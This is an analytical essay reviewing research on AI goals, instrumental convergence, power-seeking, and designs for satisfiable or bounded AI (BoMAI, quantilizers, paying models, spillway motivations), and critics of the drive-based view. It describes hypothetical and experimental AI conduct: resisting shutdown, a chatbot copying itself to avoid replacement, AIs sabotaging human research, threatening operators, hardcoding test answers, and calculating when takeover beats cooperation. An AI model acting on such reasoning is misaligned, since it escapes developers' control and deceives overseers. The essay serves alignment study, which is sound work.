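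Yudkowsky and Soares expect something closer to the second case. They say that an AI would have to give up a little to leave humans alone, so it would need a reason to do it. They compare this with the two species of chimpanzee, both of which are endangered even though many people care about them. Hardly anyone wants to harm chimpanzees, but people also want land and wood, and mild concern hasn't been enough to protect their habitat.

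Thorstad's bank example suggests the reply that an agent with many goals often won't pursue one at the expense of all the others. The calculation with 20 preferences also supports this reply, because a larger set is more likely to include a preference that holds the AI back. Predicting whether the AI will hold back therefore requires some idea of how strong each preference is, as well as how many there are.

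Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and said that its purpose was to reduce suffering. The reply shows that the model could recognise a limit that the instruction didn't mention, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody was asking about ethics.

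Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI that could be fully satisfied might be dangerous, because it might need a whole solar system or worry that people would build a rival. An AI with a more modest goal could also worry about rivals, since another AI might want the steel in its 100 clips. But it would again have at most 0.001 to gain by preventing this, unless it thought a rival was likely.

### Power and randomly chosen goals

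Tarsney asks what an agent would do if nobody knew anything about its final goals. He describes its situation as a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, with at least three outcomes possible. The agent is a maximiser with randomly generated values for the outcomes. The random process has to meet three conditions:

- Symmetry: swapping the values of different outcomes gives a set of values that is exactly as likely as the original.
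- Regularity: the process leaves some chance for every region of possible values, so it doesn't exclude any kind of goal in advance.
- Non-uniformity: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would have no goals at all.

Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. The range can be wider in four ways, with different results for the agent's choice between two positions, A and B:

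| How A gives more power than B | What the random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | It is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | It chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and more once the outcomes have swapped labels | It is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| A extends B's range in every direction once the outcomes have swapped labels | It is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |

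Swapping labels lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes. For example, one key might open a red door and a blue door, while another opens only a green door. If an agent with random goals values all three doors differently, its favourite will be the red or blue door two times out of three.

These results support several of the usual examples of instrumental convergence. An agent that survives can usually bring about much the same future as its destruction would by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. An agent that gathers free information can always ignore it. More money, energy or computing power may improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, whatever that is, though Tarsney admits that this claim requires quite a bit of idealisation.

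Real choices rarely fit the table neatly, because an agent usually gives up some options to gain others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. To see why, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving each of the other nine with a 1/9 chance. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others with a 1/12 chance.

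An agent that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It gets an expected value of 1 in the first position, where it can eliminate the bad outcome, and at most 11/12 in the second. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It gets 1/9 in the first position and 1/4 in the second. The two agents want different kinds of power, so which position gives more power depends on the agent's goals.

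Once the 100-clip agent has its clips, it will keep them in almost any future, so power is useful to it mainly for preventing a few disasters.

Tarsney finds that his results are more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser can do better than that, and power that comes close is nearly as attractive. He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases in which seeking power has very large downsides. The 100-clip agent falls under the first exception, but it would still take absolute power to gain the last 0.001 if it could do so without any sacrifice or risk. Tarsney also thinks we might learn little from convergence about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power.

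An agent that seeks power doesn't always take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with any toppings another suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes scarcer when they want different toppings and won't give way.

An earlier theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) also relies on relabelling. In their model, an agent that shuts down stays in one state forever, while an agent that keeps running can reach many states, so under most ways of assigning rewards to the states, the agent does at least as well by running as by shutting down. Thorstad replies that developers could replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland had enough states, then by the same theorem the agent would usually do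 at least as well by going there, and the developers would have an easy solution. If instead a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is also weak evidence about whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

This objection applies more to the last two rows of Tarsney's table, which depend on relabelling, than to the first two. But all four rows assume ignorance about the agent's goals, and developers train AI systems to behave in particular ways. Tarsney says it is unclear whether developers will find it hard to train away a tendency to seek power, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be close to random.

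### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

Bostrom includes cognitive enhancement on his list because a more capable system is better at achieving almost any goal. Salib, however, argues that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reasons not to. He accepts the standard arguments that powerful AI could threaten humans, and points out that an improved AI could threaten the original AI in the same way.

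He starts with a paperclip AI that builds a more powerful system to collect steel. The new system begins to take apart the hardware the paperclip AI runs on. Giving the new system a copy of the same goal may not help. If the original AI's goal is to make as many clips as possible itself, the new system will also aim to make them itself, and the two will compete for steel.

Training the new system with the same reward doesn't guarantee the same goal either. Salib imagines an AI that earned reward for making paperclips but learned to value bending metal into shape. The AI then trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster and learns to value casting. The successor makes more clips, but the original AI never valued the clips themselves, so it regards the result as a failure.

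The AI might instead modify itself in small steps and undo any step that changed its goals. Salib replies that once its goals had changed, the AI would want to keep the new ones. He thinks running on faster hardware would be safer, but he isn't sure that even this would leave its goals unchanged.

Whether an AI refrains from self-improvement depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and ensuring that an improved version shares its goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, because most people can understand it, and ensuring shared goals is the hardest, because nobody has managed it. He therefore predicts that AIs at roughly human level would prefer to pause until they had solved that problem. People could still keep improving AI without their help.

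A maximiser might build a successor even if it recognises that the successor could have a different goal. If an AI expects to make a million clips by itself, and a successor that shared its goal would make a billion, then building the successor is worth the risk whenever the chance of a shared goal is above one in 1,000. Salib thinks an AI would need extraordinary luck to get a shared goal without first working out how to ensure one. If the chance is below one in 1,000, his argument holds for the maximiser too. It fits the 100-clip agent better, because improvement could add no more than 0.001 and a successor with a different goal might melt down the clips.

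An AI that declined to improve itself might still interfere with other people's work. Salib suggests that such AIs could cooperate to stop humans from building more capable systems, for example by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. They would have the same reasons as people to fear a powerful AI with the wrong goals, and they would also risk being replaced, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

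## Designing AI goals that can be satisfied

A maximiser with the goal of making only 100 paperclips can still have reasons to recount them, guard them and take over a factory. Some researchers have therefore tried limiting other things, such as how far ahead the agent looks or how hard it searches for the best plan. Others would leave the goal unchanged and pay the AI enough that it has little to gain by disobeying.

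### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent designed to maximize reward without having an incentive to gain power in the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the session, or episode, ends before the door starts to open, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

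The agent chooses its actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode. It can't affect anything outside the room until the door opens, and by then it has received all of the episode's reward. Money or computers outside are therefore useless to it.

The argument depends on both the short episode and the sealed room. An agent that cared about later episodes might persuade the operator to go out and do something that would increase its reward next week. If the agent cared only about the current episode, it might still seize control of its reward before the episode ended if it had an internet connection.

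Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument themselves. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, where someone could change them. Suppose the agent considers one theory in which its reward is the number the operator types, and another in which its reward is the number the computer ends up storing. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything the agent has seen. But under the second theory, the agent might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number.

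To deal with this, they make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Other things being equal, the probability that the agent gives a theory at the start is proportional to

β^ℓ

Here ℓ is the number of memory cells the theory uses during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a theory that needs ten extra cells starts out about a thousand times less likely than one that doesn't. A theory in which events outside the room affect the reward has to keep track of those events as well as the room, so it should need more cells.

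Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, it becomes almost certain that the agent will eventually stop using any theory in which its actions can affect the current episode's reward through the outside world. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. It lets the mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot by doing so, which happens less and less often.

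The proof depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the theories the agent considers include the true theory of its surroundings. This requires the agent to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, which no real computer could do. The second is that any dangerous theory that is accurate enough needs more memory than the true one.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, offer some preliminary evidence for the second assumption. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they found the smallest neural network that performed better than the median. This network was 20 units wide for a task with two variables and 1,600 for the hardest task, which had 24 variables. But these tasks are mostly unrelated. The assumption requires that adding the outside world to a model of the same room always takes more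 memory, and they found no data on that.

The safety result also applies only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They admit that this is "hand-waving".

Inside the room, the agent is still a maximiser. If the operator can't tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, the agent has a reason to give the convincing one. It could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. The isolation also rules out a lot of useful work. The invoice system couldn't phone a supplier about a missing page, and a firm that gave it a phone would lose the guarantee.

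### Sampling from the better plans

Another design limits how hard an agent searches. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to the maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a set of plans that its developers trust, with a probability for each. For an invoice system, these could be all the ways in which human clerks might handle a month's invoices. The quantilizer ranks the plans by its own goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to the original probabilities. If P(a) is the probability that a clerk would choose plan a, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

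Q(a) = P(a) / q if a is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise

With q = 1, the system imitates the clerks, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to plans a clerk might choose.

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as a clerk to choose any given plan. So if one in 100,000 of the clerks' plans does serious harm, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000 for each job. With q = 0.001, it would probably sort the invoices better, but the risk could be as high as one in 100 for each job. Over 500 jobs, the chance of at least one harmful plan could reach about 5% with q = 0.1 and more than 99% with q = 0.001.

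*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilizers as appealing because developers can trust a class of actions without having to trust each action in it. But it raises the question of where the trusted probabilities would come from. Records of human clerks might supply them for processing invoices, but there are no records of people designing a safe superintelligence.

Giving every possible outcome the same probability is a poor substitute. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers that do this in its analysis of decision rules that tend to seek power. If most outcomes require the agent to stay switched on, as in Turner's shutdown example, those outcomes together get most of the probability before the agent has ranked any of them.

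Long jobs cause another problem, because a system that quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of steps up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was among the clerks. Each step may look ordinary even if a clerk would almost never take all ten. Quantilizing the whole plan at once limits the factor to ten, but the plan then has to cover every surprise in advance.

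A quantilizer also can't do much better than the people it learns from unless q is very small. If only one human plan in a million would solve a research problem, the quantilizer needs a q of around one in a million to find that plan reliably. That makes the limit on harm a million times looser, so the design suits routine work best.

### Paying for cooperation

Developers of language models usually have to deal with motives that training has already produced. In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that if a model has an unintended preference that takes few resources to satisfy, developers should consider satisfying it for as long as they don't catch the model behaving dangerously. He compares such preferences to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but a person who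 gets hungry can still be good, and stable societies try to make sure people can get food honestly.

Developers could easily satisfy a model's wish for a high score. They could also easily satisfy a wish for the training algorithm to reinforce the model's behaviour, if the model didn't care what happened to the updated weights, by calculating the update and never using it. If the model wanted the updated weights to do the company's most important work, satisfying it would be much harder. Mallen also excludes wishes to cause harm, wishes that distant people could influence, and a desire for reward as a means to long-term power.

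To find the right payment, developers would take a real task and fix a neutral outcome for a model they catch misbehaving, such as no payment. They would then offer the model a choice between a guaranteed payment S and a gamble. The gamble gives a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing the model wants most and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. They adjust S until the model is roughly indifferent between the two, so that

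value of S = 0.99 × value of the best cheap outcome + 0.01 × value of the neutral outcome

Consider a scale on which the model's neutral outcome is worth 0 and the best outcome that takes few resources to provide is worth 1. An outcome S is worth 0.99 on this scale. Developers would provide S after every job, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, unless they caught the model undermining their control. By cheating, the model could gain only 0.01 and would risk losing 0.99.

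The model also has to believe that the developers will give it what they promised. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that they will, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 to it, so it would prefer to take what it wants by force if it thought this had more than an 89.1% chance of success. If it thought there was only a 50% chance that they would keep their word, that threshold would drop to 49.5%. Mallen therefore wants developers to keep their promises even during the experiments.

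The method works best for preferences that apply to each task separately, such as wanting a high score on the current task. But if a model wants its weights stored permanently, developers can't honestly offer this repeatedly with different payments, because in the end they will either store the weights or not.

Mallen tried a version of the test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a history question and a charity donation of about $50. In one conversation the model reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it refused both options. It generally denied having preferences of its own, but Mallen isn't sure how much to believe this, because the model might have thought he would disapprove of such preferences. Two conversations are also very little evidence, and in one of them he mistakenly made the guaranteed payment at least as good as the gamble.

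### Less effort and other motives

A satisfied model might also try less hard. Mallen suggests that a desire for reward may keep a model working after its code has failed the tests ten times. People who read his drafts disagreed about this more than anything else. Some couldn't see why the model would become less useful, and others thought it almost certainly would. More training might restore the effort, but it might also make the model care less about losing the reward that satisfies it.

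*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a related failure in simpler agents. The researchers rewarded reinforcement-learning agents for relieving a need, but strictly capped the total reward they could earn this way. In both tasks, the agents relieved the need and left the task unsolved, even though solving it would have earned more at every setting the researchers checked. A modest penalty for resetting the need got the agents to do the task again. These agents could satisfy themselves, whereas in Mallen's proposal, developers would control the reward. But the experiment shows that capping a reward doesn't ensure that an agent learns to do its job once it has earned that reward.

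Some tasks can't show whether a language model is trying less hard. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a heavy-handed instruction to do well didn't improve models' scores on three standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, apparently because they do their best on these by default. The instruction did improve their persuasive essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese, so these would be better tasks for testing whether payment makes a model try less hard.

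Mallen also worries about which motives would drive a satisfied model. If 90% of a model's motivation is a desire for a high score and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first could leave the second to drive its behavior. The model would still care about losing its reward, so it would be more cautious than one that had only ever wanted power. But Mallen thinks developers should be fairly confident that no worse motive will take over. He hopes most models will be left with a genuine wish to help, and that without the need to chase a high score, they would do better work on problems that people find hard to check.

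Some preferences may also persist after a model gets what it wants. Fortune (2026) reports that in one experiment, models that could repeatedly choose a "euphoric" stimulus showed human-like levels of addiction. Such a preference would be a poor candidate for Mallen's scheme.

He accepts that the scheme would fail once AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity, because they could be nearly certain of taking what they wanted. A weaker AI might also rebel out of overconfidence. The experiments with gambles might not reveal this, because a model could treat a lottery differently from uncertainty about its own abilities.

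Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. For example, an AI that valued money at the square root of its amount would choose a guaranteed $40, worth about 6.3 to it, over a 50% chance of $100, worth 5 on average. A misaligned AI of this kind might accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that could fail.

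The payment is modest only if additional resources quickly lose value to the AI as it gains more. If utility is the square root of wealth, a 1% chance of a trillion dollars is worth as much as a guaranteed $100 million. That is far less than the $10 billion a risk-neutral AI would want, but it is still a lot to pay an invoice system.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that these AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would lose the early warnings that failed rebellions provide. The reply was that an AI could give compelling evidence of its misalignment in exchange for payment, giving people a similar warning without the damage of a rebellion.

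### A cube on a desk

One reader of Mallen's post suggested that developers should deliberately give AIs a preference that is easy to satisfy. In this proposal, the AI wants a tungsten cube to stand on a particular desk, and cares less about each later year. Its total value is

U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.231t) · c(t) dt

Here t is the time in years, and c(t) is 1 while the cube is on the desk and 0 while it isn't. Future years are discounted, so each counts for about 21% less than the one before. If the cube stays there forever, the total is 1/0.231, or about 4.33. The first three years, which is roughly how long people would use the AI, contribute half of this total, and the next three contribute a quarter.

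Suppose the AI believes that cooperating gives it a 98% chance of keeping the cube on the desk forever and a 2% chance of losing it at once. Cooperating is then worth 0.98 × 4.33, or about 4.24. If a failed takeover would also mean losing the cube at once, a takeover with a 90% chance of keeping the cube is worth only about 3.90. Taking over is better than cooperating only if it has more than a 98% chance of keeping the cube.

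If the 2% is instead the chance of losing the cube each year, cooperating is worth about 3.98. A takeover that could protect the cube forever would then be worthwhile if its chance of success were above about 92%. Without discounting, the distant future would outweigh everything else. A cooperative AI could expect the cube to last about 50 years, but a successful takeover would protect it forever, so even a tiny chance of success would make a takeover worthwhile.

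Discounting doesn't limit how much an agent wants at any one time. A paperclip maximiser with the same discount rate would value a million clips three years from now as much as 500,000 today. It would still want as many clips as possible, but it would want them sooner. The cube preference is easy to satisfy because a second cube would add no value.

The cube goal can be satisfied without interfering with training, and it is fairly clear what counts as success. But the reader who proposed it guessed that developers would find it easier to make an AI crave reward, which it would probably crave anyway, and that this was reason enough to choose reward instead.

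### A test with a programming model

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* develops the reward version. Just as a spillway safely releases excess water from a dam, the proposal would direct the effects of faulty training rewards into one harmless motive, a desire to score well on the current task. Developers would then tell the deployed model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. This works only if the model believes them and its motives stay stable.

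*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers gave it programming problems that each included an incorrect test, which a correct program would fail. The model could still pass by writing the expected answers directly into its program. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

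Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught the model about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 that cares about its score only until it is sure of getting full marks. They also trained it on 200 examples in which PRISM-4 wasn't sure of its score and decided to cheat. During reinforcement learning, they told the model that its desire for a score was unsatisfied, and it learned to cheat. When they then tested it on new problems and told it that the desire was satisfied, it cheated about 10% of the time. A model trained without the 200 examples cheated about 100% of the time.

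The researchers compared this with telling the model to cheat during training, so that it would associate cheating with the instruction. The cheating rate in later tests was about 50% with the best general instruction and about 0% with one that described the exact trick. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models told to cheat had no preparatory training.

The result shows that a promise of full marks can change what a model does, but the setting was favourable. The 200 examples used the same kind of cheating that the model later learned, and developers often couldn't predict what kind that would be. When the model's desire was unsatisfied, it also cheated on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned full marks. A model that only wanted a high score would have had no reason to cheat there, so the researchers concluded that it hadn't properly learned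 the motive they intended. The experiment also didn't measure whether satisfying the model made it less useful, because the model had nothing useful to learn from the faulty problems.

### Whether developers can identify the goal

Cohen and colleagues can stipulate that their agent maximises reward within an episode, but developers who train a language model can't. If a model cheats out of habit, a promise of full marks would have no effect. For example, it might have learned to skip difficult tests whenever it encounters them, regardless of how this affects its score. Redwood Research calls such habits reflexive and accepts that satisfying the model wouldn't remove them.

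*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to look for the more general motive. It cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests for reward-seeking by training a model on made-up documents that give it contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards, then comparing its behaviour under each belief. A model that seeks reward should change its behaviour to match the belief, while one that acts from habit should carry on as before. The paper applies this method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Both had become more sensitive to beliefs about the grader than the models they came from,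 which suggests that their training had strengthened a general interest in reward as well as particular hacks.

This test helps a developer learn whether a promised score would influence a model, but it covers only one motive. If an invoice model's beliefs about its grader had no effect on its behavior, the developer would still not know what motivated it instead.

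## What evolution gives animals and training gives AI

A developer who can't identify a model's motives from its behaviour can still ask what motives its training was likely to produce. People who expect an intelligent machine to resent its work are usually thinking of animals, because every intelligent creature they have met evolved. Evolution gave those creatures hunger, fear and a strong interest in staying alive. Several critics argue that there is no comparable reason for training to give an AI these drives.

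### The creature frame and the resource frame

Drexler, who proposed organising AI as a collection of services, published one version of this argument in November 2025 and revised it in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*. In the usual way of thinking, which he calls the creature frame, people expect a capable AI to be a single agent that pursues its own goals, preserves itself and resists constraints. In his alternative, the resource frame, AI is a pool of abilities that people can shape, combine and direct, so they ask what they can build with it rather than what it will want.

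Drexler starts from the principle that what a process selects determines what survives. Evolution selects whole organisms. A rabbit that dies before reproducing leaves no copies of its genes, however good its eyesight was. Every ancestor of every living animal, going back billions of years, stayed alive long enough to reproduce. Self-preservation was therefore a precondition for every other ability.

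In machine learning, developers select parameters, architectures, training procedures and data. An algorithm changes the parameters by a rule of roughly this form:

new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the loss

The loss measures how badly the model did on the training task, for example how little probability it gave to the word that came next. It has no term for whether the model will still be running next week. Unlike the dead rabbit, a poor version of the model halfway through training isn't wasted, because the algorithm builds the next version from it. Bats can't inherit the wings of birds, but if one team finds a better architecture, other teams can copy it.

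Drexler then lists traits that organisms need and AI systems can do without:

| Trait | Why organisms need it | How an AI can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The species dies out otherwise | Developers build and copy the system |
| Self-modification | Organisms have to grow, heal and learn | Developers update the system from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends an organism's contribution to evolution | Users start a copy when they need one |
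| Acting on the world | An organism must act to survive | A stored model lasts without doing anything |
| Goal-directedness | All of an organism's abilities serve its fitness | The system can learn abilities without having goals of its own |

He accepts that long and complex work will require some continuity, such as accumulated skills and a lasting understanding of the job, but he thinks knowledge can carry over without a self that persists. For example, a thousand copies of an invoice model could each work for a day and then end. The developers could use what all of them had encountered to update the next thousand, without any copy needing a desire to survive.

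The training loss has no term for survival, which removes one reason to expect a survival drive but doesn't rule one out. The loss has no term for knowing French either, and models still learn French. Drexler allows that particular training methods or designs can produce agency. He calls such agency "contingent" and contrasts it with the foundational drives of animals, which organise everything else the animal does. He thinks developers can correct contingent agency by changing the conditions that produced it.

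### Breeding for usefulness

Selection still shapes AI systems, but people do the selecting, and they keep whatever seems useful or pleasing. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals. Breeders selected cattle for docility and milk, and dogs for work and companionship, which generally made the animals less fit for life in the wild. He therefore worries less about an AI that fights for survival than about one that is very good at giving people what they appear to want. He gives the example of social media, where algorithms that kept people's attention also produced addiction and polarisation.

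The comparison supports his case against a drive for survival, but it gives less reason to expect that an AI would be content. Breeders who wanted good sheepdogs got border collies, which are known to get restless when they have nothing to herd. This suggests that selecting an animal for its usefulness can make it want the work itself. An AI with a similar motive would happily sort invoices and might not want to stop.

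### When the convergence argument applies

Drexler says the arguments for instrumental convergence are correct when a system acts on a final goal and doesn't merely reason about one. For example, a model that explains what a paperclip maximiser would do has no reason to collect steel. He doesn't claim that AI systems can't behave in goal-directed ways, that AI development is free of serious risks, or that capable systems are automatically safe.

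The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton leaves this condition out. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He had told an audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers planned to replace it. The article compares his story with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems. The researchers had told the chatbot that it must advance renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a company email that explained the coming shutdown and how it might copy itself.

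These transcripts are poor evidence for a spontaneous will to live, but they fit Drexler's condition well. The instruction supplied an overriding goal, and the chatbot then treated its own survival as a means of achieving it. The condition may also be easier to meet than he suggests. An agent working on a week-long job has the same reason to object to being switched off as an agent with a permanent goal, at least until the job is done.

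The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave Quanta a different reply to Hinton. She said that someone asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop them. Like Thorstad's example of the bank he wouldn't rob, hers shows only how an agent with human-like restraint would behave.

### Evolved drives and programmed goals

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), quotes Drexler with approval and argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures' goals, in his view, are bundles of drives that stay the same in every context and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve it. Digital systems' goals are narrow, short-sighted and dependent on context, and involve no self. He thinks stories about AI taking over the world slip into treating AI's goals as if they were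 the evolved kind.

Boudry applies the distinction to deception. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings doesn't intend anything, but its genes benefit from the deception because they spread when it works. A deployed language model that deceives a user doesn't benefit in this way, because its future copies don't depend on whether the user believed it. He therefore regards the model's behaviour as only the appearance of deception, though he accepts that the appearance could be worrying enough.

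This is true of a deployed model with fixed weights. During training, however, the algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, including telling falsehoods that fooled the person or program giving the score. So a habit of deceiving can spread through the model's weights even though the model as a whole never reproduces.

Boudry's division also leaves out goals that training produces by accident. Developers don't program goals into language models, although Boudry says that AI systems don't want anything beyond what people have programmed into them. Developers reward behaviour, and as the invoice checker example showed, that doesn't determine the motive behind it. Boudry compares developers with dog breeders, who for thousands of years chose animals by their traits without understanding the genetics. A breeder who selects for obedience may get a dog that loves its owner or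 one that fears him. An accidental goal would be neither an evolved drive nor a programmed target, and Boudry's argument doesn't show that it must be narrow or short-lived.

One of Boudry's readers objected that within about a year, AI had gone from chatbots without goals to agents that pursued goals for around an hour. The reader expected agents with coherent long-term goals soon. Boudry does allow for one way AI could acquire drives like an animal's. If AI systems copied themselves in the wild, millions of rounds of natural selection might produce an instinct for self-preservation, so he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

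### Values that begin with a body

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) thinks all values began with the living cell. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Evolution then added what he calls vicarious selectors, which reject a dangerous action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous.

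A language model doesn't maintain itself. If the power fails, the model stops and does nothing to restore it. Heylighen therefore says that language models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, and that their goals come from their users. He adds that even a model that writes about being upset is unchanged afterwards, apart from the text of the conversation.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo described to Quanta Magazine what it would take for a machine to care about its survival. He imagined a robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise and overheats when it practises too much. It would have to look after itself all the time. Asked to do a job, it might answer, "Isn't it better if I do it tomorrow?" This robot would be discontented, much like the AI people commonly imagine, but its discontent would come from its fragile body, which a robot could have without being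 especially intelligent.

The Quanta article concludes that self-preservation must be the core goal rather than a subgoal. That would be right if caring about survival always meant valuing it for its own sake. But Hinton's argument requires only that survival be useful, and a machine could block its off switch for that reason even if it had no body that might break down.

Heylighen goes further than Drexler and Boudry, because he denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. His reason is the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces

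30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. Any intelligent system has to ignore nearly all of its options, and Heylighen thinks values tell it which ones to ignore. Language models learned this from human writing, in which practical sense and moral sense are mixed together. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it won't suggest using human flesh, because almost nothing people have written makes that a plausible next step.

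Chess is a poor example for Heylighen's purpose. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that networks with random initial settings learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing any human games. The networks learned which moves to consider by being trained to win. An intelligent system does need a way to ignore irrelevant options, but it can get one from a single narrow goal. Learning this way may be much harder outside games, where the rules are open-ended and results come slowly, but Heylighen would have to show that it is impossible.

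He also argues that a maximiser could never eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips, because the list would include termites, sunspots and nesting birds. But a maximiser could deal with the most likely obstacles without a complete list, and a person about to switch it off would be one of them.

### Where the critics disagree

Drexler, Boudry and Heylighen all expect AI to lack an animal's drives, but parts of their reasoning conflict. Drexler relies on the orthogonality thesis when he argues that people can have intelligent AI without an agent that pursues its own ends. Heylighen thinks intelligence and values can't be separated in a language model, because it absorbs human values along with human knowledge. If Heylighen is right, the abilities Drexler describes come with human preferences, which could include a dislike of drudgery.

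Drexler considers the convergence argument valid for any system that acts on final goals, while Heylighen thinks no system could carry out the plans it describes. Heylighen treats human writing mainly as a source of decent values, whereas Drexler thinks it is one of the influences that could lead a model to behave as if it wanted power or survival. Boudry accepts that models copy deceptive people, but he doesn't think they do so out of self-interest.

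### Learning discontent from human text

Drexler calls the influence of human writing on AI the "mimicry channel". Language models learn to imitate the thinking of people who want to keep living, gain power and pursue long-term plans, and they can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts them. He thinks such patterns are easier to change than an animal's drives because they depend on context.

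Marks and colleagues give a more detailed account they call the persona selection model. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many kinds of character, because predicting a story or a forum argument requires some idea of what the people in it want. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

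This explains some otherwise puzzling experimental results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. When the requests in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the models' wider behavior didn't change in this way, because writing the code was just following instructions.

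Other work suggests that models learn about character early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits, and that researchers can turn up or down, within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model. Most of these patterns could still steer the model's behaviour after it had become an assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotional content was as easy to read from the internal activity of base models, which have had only pretraining, as from that of models with further training. Both results fit the idea that later training works with characters the model learned in pretraining. But a novelist can portray a bored clerk without being bored, so neither result shows that an assistant has the emotions or motives it can represent.

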